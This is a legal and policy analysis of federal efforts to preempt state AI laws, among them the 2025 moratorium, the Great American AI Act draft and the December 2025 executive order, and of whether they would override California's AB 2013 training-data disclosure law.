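# Federal Attempts to Override State AI Laws and What They Mean for California's AB 2013

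## What AB 2013 requires and how federal action can override a state law

AB 2013 is a California law that requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce content such as text, images, video or audio, to publish a summary of the data used to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and its first deadline was January 1, 2026. Since 2025, Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override many state AI laws, including AB 2013. They first tried a ten-year moratorium on enforcement, which the Senate removed from a budget bill, and then an executive order in December 2025. Whether such efforts can override AB 2013 depends on what the law requires and how the federal government can override state law.

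Jacqui Irwin, who wrote AB 2013, is a former engineer who joined the State Assembly in 2014 and represents parts of Ventura and Los Angeles Counties. According to her office's *Biography*, she co-chairs a national task force of state legislators on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate* cites a list from her office of 13 other technology and cybersecurity bills she has written, most of which passed.

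Irwin presented the bill as a consumer measure. In her statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, she argues that people could use the information to decide whether to trust an AI system, compare it with competitors, or work around its shortcomings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) adds that knowing about training data helps outsiders find bias, privacy, and copyright problems.

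### Who must publish a summary

AB 2013 occupies sections 3110 and 3111 of the California Civil Code, both reproduced in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (AGORA, 2024). It defines a developer as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A tool that a company offers only to its corporate affiliates, or a hospital only to its medical staff, falls outside this definition. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance. This can include fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model and offers the result to the public may therefore have to provide its own summary of training data, as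 *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal of Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains. The law has no company-size threshold or general exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The duty covers generative AI systems, and substantial modifications of them, that were released on or after January 1, 2022 and are available to Californians, whether or not users pay. Developers had until January 1, 2026 to post the documentation on their websites for systems already on the market, and must post it for newer systems before making them available. "Training" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, so the documentation must cover more than the data a model first learns from. An industry coalition that included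 the trade group TechNet objected to this breadth and asked legislators to confine the bill to high-risk AI. Legislators instead limited the final law to generative AI. The version before the Senate committee in June 2024 had still covered all AI.

Three kinds of system are exempt:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, for example by detecting security incidents or resisting fraud
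- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace
- systems that a developer builds for national security, military or defense purposes and makes available only to a federal entity

### What the summary must cover

Section 3111 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets and lists 12 topics for it, which fall into a few groups.

| Group | What the developer must disclose |
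|---|---|
| Origin | The sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Size and content | The number of data points, in ranges or estimates where necessary; the types of data points |
| Legal status | Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain; whether they include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information |
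| Purpose and processing | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose; whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues; when it first used the datasets |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used artificially generated data |

The list is a minimum, since the statute introduces it with "including, but not limited to." Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained during the legislative debate that this phrase left companies unsure what the state expected of them. In 2025 the legislature re-enacted section 3111 in a routine code-maintenance bill, AB 1170, and the text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) does not change the substance.

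An earlier draft of AB 2013 required a description of each dataset. The Assembly committee's staff worried that competitors might combine these details and infer exactly what had gone into a model, even if no single detail was a business secret. The committee therefore proposed a "high-level summary" of the datasets as a whole. Later amendments also removed a requirement to publish sample values from the data.

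The legislature never defined "high-level." The law also has no provision on trade secrets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Companies therefore had to decide how much to disclose, and the first large developers to comply disclosed little.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, for example, covers all of the company's public systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI lists its sources as publicly available data, data from partnerships with third parties, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says its datasets contain "trillions of tokens" (a token is a small unit of data, in text often a word or part of one). It also says that some of the data may be under copyright and some may include personal information, that it began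 collecting data in about 2018, and that it first used its datasets in 2021. A novelist could not tell from this summary whether OpenAI had trained on her books, because the company doesn't name any datasets, owners or partners. The law firm Goodwin noted in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that OpenAI also doesn't explain how it collects public data. Goodwin's lawyers read the generality as a deliberate attempt to touch on every topic without exposing trade secrets.

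It is debatable whether that is enough. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston examined the longer document posted by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and concluded that it falls short of the statute. Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens," which Johnston believes is at least 10,000 times too low, and he could not find the dates when the datasets were first used. He considers OpenAI's summary similarly vague, but leaves it to courts and regulators to decide how vague a summary can legally be.

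### How California can enforce the law

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected enforcement to come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that statute, a violation of another law can count as an unlawful practice. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can ask a court for an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is hard to predict how a court would count violations when the offense is one missing or inadequate web page.

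Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. The industry coalition wanted AB 2013 to expressly bar private lawsuits. The committee's staff saw no need for such a clause, and the final law does not contain one.

The governor's proposed budget for 2025–26 included one position and $340,000 for the California Department of Justice to enforce AB 2013, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025). The money would come from a fund that collects penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and pays for consumer-protection cases. That is a small commitment for a law that applies to every developer that offers generative AI to the public, but one successful case by the attorney general would be enough to show other companies how much detail the state expects.

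### How Washington can displace a state law

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces a state law. Its basis is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into types according to how Congress expresses its intent to displace state law.

In express preemption, Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from making or enforcing certain laws. Disputes then center on the statute's wording. A clause that bars state laws "related to" a subject may cover many laws, and Congress often adds a savings clause, which exempts some categories of state law from the ban. For AB 2013, the questions would be whether the ban covers a training-data law and whether a savings clause exempts it.

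Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have left no room for the states. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment.

Conflict preemption arises when a state law conflicts with a federal one, and it has two forms. The first, impossibility, applies when a company cannot obey both laws. For instance, if Congress ordered developers to keep their data sources confidential, they could not also disclose them under AB 2013. The second applies when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. A federal disclosure standard that Congress meant as a ceiling might displace AB 2013 on this ground, even if a developer could comply with both.

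In all these cases, courts try to determine what Congress intended. They sometimes begin with a presumption against preemption, under which a federal statute does not override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. States cannot count on this presumption, because the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed about what remains of it.

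A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even if there is no relevant federal statute. One possible ground is the First Amendment's protection of speech. Another is the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that the Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. It applies even when Congress has not legislated (hence "dormant"). A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive in relation to the local benefits. A state rule for a product with a national market is not invalid merely because it affects companies elsewhere, as almost any such rule does. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on the sale of pork, although most of the producers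 they affected were in other states. AB 2013 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to argue that its burden on interstate commerce is excessive.

Congress can also influence state law less directly by attaching conditions to federal grants, which a state must accept to receive the money. The state law stays valid, but the state has a financial reason to repeal it or leave it unenforced. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold a share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but it has also set limits. Conditions must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the grant, and they must not be coercive. In 2012 the Court held that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding was coercive. Federal efforts to use grant conditions against state AI laws have relied mainly on BEAD, a $42.45 billion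 broadband grant program.

### Why an executive order is not enough

The law firm Steptoe explains in *Executive Order on AI* that an executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and that preemption requires federal law. The president therefore cannot cancel a state statute just by signing an order. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes the same point about the December 2025 order and adds that the order does not purport to preempt state laws by itself.

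An executive order can, however, have preemptive force if it rests on a power that a statute or the Constitution gives the president, according to Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a legal guide from a workers' rights group. Similarly, federal agencies' regulations can preempt state law, but only within the authority that Congress has delegated to them. The Supreme Court has held that without such authority an agency "literally has no power to act." A president who wants to override state AI laws without new legislation therefore has to work through others. He can direct the Justice Department to sue states, ask agencies to use their existing authority, and put conditions on grants where the law permits it, though each of these steps can fail in court.

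AB 2013's exposure to each of these routes depends on its design. It applies only to AI, so a federal ban on state "AI laws" would cover it much more clearly than it would cover a general consumer-protection statute that also applies to AI products. It regulates developers, so a federal statute that reserved the regulation of AI development to the federal government could override it, even if states remained free to regulate how people use AI. It also requires companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, so an opponent can challenge AB 2013 on that ground without waiting for Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI has done so in a lawsuit that is still pending, and Popular AI reported at the end of November 2026 that the duty to disclose remained in effect.

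## The proposals in Congress and whether they would reach AB 2013

Members of Congress have proposed preempting state AI laws since May 2025, but none of their proposals has become law. The House moratorium would almost certainly have stopped California from enforcing AB 2013. Later proposals used different wording, and their effect on AB 2013 is less clear.

### The House moratorium, clause by clause

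Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the moratorium to resolve what he called a patchwork of state rules. His committee approved the budget bill containing it 30 to 24, along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). The full House passed the bill, H.R. 1, by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Shortly before that vote, Republicans limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

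The final House text appears in the *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) from the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure. For ten years after enactment, the moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could have kept their existing AI laws and passed new ones. President Trump signed H.R. 1 on July 4, 2025, so if the moratorium had stayed in the bill, AB 2013's first deadline would have fallen about six months into it.

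The exceptions are hard to follow. The table applies each part of the House text to AB 2013.

| House text | AB 2013 |
|---|---|
| Ban on enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce | Covered: it imposes a duty on developers of generative AI, who generally offer their systems nationwide |
| Condition for exemption: the law's "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline permits and similar procedures | Not met: its purpose is to inform the public |
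| Condition for exemption: the law imposes no substantive "data-handling, documentation" or similar requirement, unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law treats comparable non-AI systems the same way | Not met: it requires documentation, and only from developers of generative AI |
| Condition for exemption: the law imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and treats AI like comparable systems | Met: it charges nothing |
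| Separate exemption for provisions that carry a criminal penalty | Not met: enforcement is civil |

The third row is the most damaging for California, because AB 2013 also uses the word "documentation" for what developers must post. The House listed documentation among the requirements it treated as imposed on AI systems, even though only a company can write documentation. This seems to weaken two arguments the state could have made, that a high-level summary is not a "substantive" requirement and that AB 2013 regulates companies and not their systems.

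The exception for generally applicable laws wouldn't have protected AB 2013 either, because the law imposes no duties on a company that sells stock photographs taken by people, even though that company may compete directly with an image generator. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to all businesses, but the duty being enforced would still come from AB 2013. It is less clear whether the House's ban would have covered private lawsuits. The House barred enforcement by a "State or political subdivision," and a consumer who sues is neither, but a company could argue that a state court enforces the law whenever it orders compliance.

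It is also unclear how the conditions fit together. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, which criticizes the "double-negative nested exceptions," lists laws that impose no fee or bond as a separate exempt category. On that reading, AB 2013 would have been exempt because it charges no fee, but so would most other state AI laws, leaving the moratorium little to cover. The House also joined the first three conditions with "and," which suggests that a law had to meet all of them. A court would probably have preferred that reading, and AB 2013 does not meet all three conditions.

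In June 2025 Goodwin, the law firm whose lawyers later analyzed OpenAI's summary, told developers that the moratorium would preempt California's laws regulating AI, but advised them to keep preparing for AB 2013 in the meantime. A month earlier, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), the firm had been more cautious about the exception for generally applicable laws, which it expected to cause litigation over many state laws.

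The moratorium's defenders also expected it to cover rules like AB 2013. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, thought it would at least cover AI-specific state standards for data handling and documentation. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They warned that courts might use the presumption against preemption to limit the ban to laws directly about AI. AB 2013 is such a law, so the ban would have covered it even under that narrower reading.

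A more serious doubt was whether Congress could enact such a ban at all. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, explaining that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties rather than states. Opponents could argue that the moratorium failed this test because it set no federal rules for AI companies and only told states what not to do. Supporters could point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also forbids state regulation. The Court in *Murphy* accepted that law because it gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and the moratorium arguably gave AI companies a similar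 right.

### How Senate rules changed the moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions in a reconciliation bill that are "extraneous" to the budget, and keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes. Frazier and Thierer explain that the moratorium was vulnerable because it might have no effect on federal spending or revenue, or an effect that was "merely incidental" to its policy aim.

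The House had placed the moratorium alongside a $500 million appropriation for AI at the Commerce Department, so supporters could argue that it was part of a spending program. They also argued that a uniform national market would raise economic growth and therefore tax revenue. Even some who liked the policy had doubts about the procedure. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single federal rule, told Fortune (2025) he was unsure the ban could survive the procedure.

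Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a spending condition. Under the text his committee released on June 5, 2025, a state that wanted money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, contrasts this condition with the House bill's direct prohibition. Under the Senate version, California could still have enforced AB 2013, but only by giving up the BEAD money.

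According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Cruz had to redraft the condition after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns. He tied the condition to a new $500 million for states instead of all BEAD funding. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states' existing broadband money was still at risk. Which money was at risk mattered for AB 2013 because California could have turned down a share of $500 million much more easily than its whole broadband grant.

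At the end of June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The compromise shortened the pause to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety online and the use of a person's name, image or voice, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. AB 2013 fits none of those subjects, so California could not have accepted the money and still required developers to disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material.

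Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also attributes the defeat to how its drafters shaped it to fit reconciliation, and doesn't conclude that nearly every senator rejects a ban on state AI laws.

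### Is a single national rule better?

Supporters of the moratorium pointed out that AI products cross state lines. Moreno told Fortune that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. The Markup, citing the Transparency Coalition, reported that legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills in 2025 by mid-May. Many of these bills never pass, but Frazier and Thierer argue that even two states with different reporting and audit rules could impose substantial costs on small developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became the main House advocate of preemption, said the moratorium would help small companies and was not a favor to Big Tech. He also feared that delay would make a national law harder to pass, because state legislators become attached to the frameworks they have written.

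AB 2013 gives this argument some support. A two-person startup has the same duty as OpenAI, and it may know less about its data if it builds on someone else's model. Goodwin warned in 2025 that developers who rely on third-party datasets might find it infeasible to verify licenses or detect personal information. Other states have considered bills modeled on AB 2013, and if each added its own topics, developers would need several summaries or one that covered every state's topics. So far, though, the burden looks modest, since one web page serves the whole country and OpenAI covered all its public systems in a few paragraphs.

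Critics mainly objected that the moratorium offered no federal protection in place of the state laws. In May 2025, Blackburn said Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law of its own. Attorneys general from 40 states opposed the measure, as did 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators in a joint letter. The Center for American Progress prefers a law modeled on the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. AB 2013 could survive under such a law even if Congress required less disclosure.

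Frazier and Thierer reply that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still protect people, and that states could write new rules in technology-neutral terms. That is a good answer for many harms, since a state can ban discrimination in lending whether or not a bank uses AI. It is less convincing for AB 2013, because no general law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a technology-neutral version of that requirement would make little sense for products that have no training data.

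In May 2025, Irwin and more than 30 other California legislators of both parties wrote to House leaders and the state's congressional delegation to oppose the moratorium. They called a decade-long ban on state regulation "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional," according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, and cited *Murphy* for the constitutional point. Their examples of harm mostly concern children, such as AI-generated sexual images of minors and chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with them, and do not include training data. The signatories also conceded that a patchwork of state rules is undesirable and said they would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI. AB 2013 is not limited to high-risk systems, so a federal law of the kind they support might not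 include anything like it.

### From the defense bill to a bipartisan draft

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, thought preemption could be revived after the Senate vote through another reconciliation bill or through a bipartisan compromise, which it considered particularly unlikely. Republicans tried again in September 2025, when Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced a separate bill for a temporary moratorium, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), and Cruz published a legislative framework that included preemption.

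In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill. President Trump supported the effort and wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The leaders gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. They had not published a text, so we cannot know whether their version would have covered AB 2013. Trump signed the executive order on December 11.

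Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had attacked the 2025 moratorium as "blanket immunity" for tech companies. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its cybersecurity abilities changed her mind. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and asked for comments before introducing it.

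The draft combines preemption with federal rules for frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits. Many of these requirements come from state laws such as California's SB 53, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. In exchange, states would lose the power to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, AB 2013 could probably take effect again, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

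### Would the draft reach AB 2013?

In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists AB 2013 first among the laws the draft would preempt. The office objects that startups and open-source developers must comply with AB 2013 alongside the largest companies. It says the draft would instead concentrate transparency duties on frontier developers.

The draft would do more than that explanation justifies. Congress could exempt small developers from AB 2013 and leave the duty in place for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the draft would release them all. The draft's own transparency rules would not replace that duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists what a frontier developer would have to publish with a new model. The list includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and risk assessments, but not the sources of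 its training data. Under a separate section, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would design a template for documenting models and their data. The template might include the date when a model's training data ends, but developers would not have to use the template.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is also worded less decisively than Trahan's office suggests. It defines "development" as a developer's acts before a model's deployment, such as training and fine-tuning, and "deployment" as making the model available for use. The ban does not apply to state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, including the "offering" of any system or service built on a model.

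California could argue that AB 2013 regulates exactly that. The law requires developers who offer a generative AI system to the public to post a summary of their training data, but it doesn't tell them which data to use or how to train. A company that trains a model and never releases it doesn't have to post one. For systems that were already on the market, the duty plainly arose after deployment.

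A developer would answer that every item in the summary concerns how it built the model, and that it must publish the summary for a new system before release, while the system is still in development under the draft's definition. It could also cite the sponsors' stated purpose of preempting state rules that target model development. Both readings are plausible. Trahan's list shows what one sponsor intended, but a court would give more weight to the enacted text. The 2025 House text was much clearer on this point because it mentioned documentation, and the sponsors could settle the matter by adding training-data disclosure to their definition.

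The exception for laws of general applicability wouldn't protect AB 2013 here either, but it would preserve other ways to learn about training data. Copyright law would still apply, for example, so an author who sued a developer could seek evidence about its datasets in court. She would first need grounds to sue, though, while anyone can read the summary that AB 2013 requires developers to publish.

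Critics of the draft dispute its division between development and deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that developers control the training data and do all the core safety work, so a state that may regulate only deployment cannot address problems at their source. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labor also resisted the draft. The White House, too, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

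### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Congress did not pass a national AI standard before the midterms. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election concerned electricity costs. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

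Republicans first tried to pass a moratorium through reconciliation. The majority party controls that process, so the change means they will need Democratic votes to use it from January. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Preemption will therefore probably require a bargain much like the Obernolte–Trahan draft, in which Democrats get federal safety rules and Republicans get limits on state laws.

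A Democratic Congress is less likely to pass a blanket moratorium, but it could still override AB 2013. Trahan's draft would turn much of SB 53 into federal law, while her office proposes to give up AB 2013 without a federal equivalent. If other Democrats accept that trade, AB 2013's defenders will need to get a size threshold or an explicit exemption for training-data disclosure into the bill before it passes, or else rely on the argument about "offering" in court.

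## The December 2025 executive order and its effect on AB 2013

President Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025, three weeks before AB 2013's first deadline. AB 2013 resembles one kind of law the order directs officials to identify, and none of the order's exceptions protects it. But by early December 2026 the order had not changed anyone's duties under AB 2013, because agencies had carried out only parts of the order, and those parts did not affect the law.

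### What the order tells agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Trump wants Congress to replace these laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until then, he directs several agencies to act against them. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so each of these measures needs more than the order to override one.

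| Part of the order | What it could do to a state law | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force (section 3) | Get a court to block the law or strike it down | A lawsuit, and a judge who finds the law unconstitutional, preempted or otherwise unlawful |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws (section 4) | Nothing directly, but it marks the law for lawsuits and funding conditions | A published evaluation of state AI laws |
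| BEAD condition (section 5(a)) | Give the state a financial reason to drop the law | The Commerce list, a policy notice, and authority under the BEAD statute |
| Conditions on other grants (section 5(b)) | Get the state to promise not to enforce the law while it receives the money | A review by each agency, and enough discretion under each grant program |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard (section 6) | Preempt conflicting state laws | The Commerce list, a formal proceeding, a rule, and authority from Congress |
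| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement (section 7) | Support the argument that federal consumer law preempts some state rules on AI outputs | The statement, and a court that accepts its reasoning |
| Recommendation for legislation (section 8) | Preempt the law outright | An act of Congress |

A state loses BEAD money only if Commerce has listed one of its laws, and the FCC has 90 days after Commerce publishes the list to open a proceeding. The task force doesn't have to wait for the list, because it can challenge any state AI law it considers inconsistent with the order's policy. A lawsuit could also have financial consequences before a judge rules, since section 5(b) covers laws the task force has challenged as well as those Commerce has listed.

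If California accepted a grant in exchange for a promise not to enforce AB 2013, the promise would bind the state, but private parties could argue that they were still free to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Where AB 2013 fits

Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to identify at least two kinds of state law. The first kind requires AI models to alter their "truthful outputs." AB 2013 doesn't do this, because it governs what a developer posts on its website, not what a model tells users. The second kind "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

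AB 2013 compels developers to disclose information. The courts must decide whether it does so unconstitutionally, but the order's use of "may" arguably lets Commerce list the law before they rule. Commerce could also list AB 2013 as "onerous" without relying on the First Amendment, though that is harder to argue when OpenAI met the law's requirements with a few paragraphs. Developers would still have to comply with AB 2013 if Commerce listed it on either ground.

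In the order, Trump criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination," meaning AI-driven decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. A draft that leaked in November 2025 also included criticism of SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock (2025) thought that removing this criticism changed the likelihood of action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

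None of the order's specific exceptions covers AB 2013. They are for child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. Bullock points out that they also appear only in section 8, so they limit the legislation that the White House recommends but not lawsuits or funding conditions. Section 8 also allows exceptions for "other topics as shall be determined," which the White House could have used to protect training-data disclosure, but nothing required it to.

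California might get slightly more help from the order's introduction, where Trump says the national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected." AB 2013 serves that aim by requiring developers to disclose whether their datasets include copyrighted material. But the task force measures state laws against the policy in section 2, which mentions only AI dominance and minimal regulatory burden. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, call the copyright language ambiguous and find no promise that agencies will spare state laws on copyright. California couldn't enforce such a promise anyway, because section 9 says the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

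### What commentators expected

Few commentators discussed AB 2013 specifically. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) lists it with SB 53 among the laws likely to attract scrutiny, because both impose transparency duties on developers. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) includes it among four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026), which the law firm published five days before the list was due, doesn't name AB 2013, but it says Commerce was reviewing transparency duties on "generative AI models and training data," which closely describes the law.

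Other predictions were about California's laws in general. Klapper and colleagues expected the administration to target the most comprehensive legislation in Colorado and California, but they weren't sure that Commerce would list the many narrower state laws on transparency and similar subjects. AB 2013 is one of these narrower laws, so a forecast of conflict with California is only weak evidence that the administration would target AB 2013.

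Some supporters of the order didn't object to transparency rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's agenda, wanted a federal framework to distinguish protections such as transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." That distinction favors AB 2013, which is purely a transparency rule.

Whatever effect they expected the order to have, the law firms advised companies to keep complying with state law. ZwillGen warned clients not to treat the order as a safe harbor.

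### Legal objections to the order

The order suggests suing states mainly on two grounds, the dormant Commerce Clause and preemption by existing federal regulations. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicts that neither would succeed against the most significant state AI laws. The firm knows of no federal regime that would preempt those laws. It also expects courts to reject the Commerce Clause argument after *National Pork Producers*, the 2023 decision that upheld California's pork rules.

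Supporters of that argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The Court weighed the burden on interstate commerce against the local benefit. Bullock replies that judges are unlikely to second-guess a legislature's view that an AI law's benefits justify its burdens. Morrison Foerster is less dismissive, noting that courts have used the dormant Commerce Clause to strike down strict health and safety laws. Still, AB 2013 would be an odd test case because its burden is small.

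The task force can also sue on any other ground that the attorney general thinks valid, which could include the First Amendment. A First Amendment claim is probably the greater danger for AB 2013, but xAI has already made that argument in its own lawsuit, so the Justice Department would add the federal government's support more than a new theory. Klapper and colleagues also question whether the department has authority to bring some of these suits against states.

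The FCC's task is the closest match to AB 2013 because it concerns a national disclosure standard, but its legal basis is among the weakest. Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services such as cellphone service, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers think that AI will usually count as an "information service," which the agency can regulate only incidentally. The FCC cannot preempt state law in areas it cannot regulate. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has suggested using section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state rules that prevent a company from providing telecommunications. A requirement to post a summary of training data seems unlikely to do that. According to Bullock, Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, reviewed the case law and called the FCC route "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

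The FTC's policy statement matters less to AB 2013. The statement concerns state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, and policy statements don't have the force of law.

The BEAD condition is harder to judge. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money among the states, and Bullock sees nothing in the statute that lets officials withhold it for unrelated policy goals. To link the funding to AI policy, the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. AB 2013 illustrates how weak that link is, since a developer's web page about its datasets has no obvious effect on laying cable.

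In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island rejected a similar tactic, ruling that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The judge found that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

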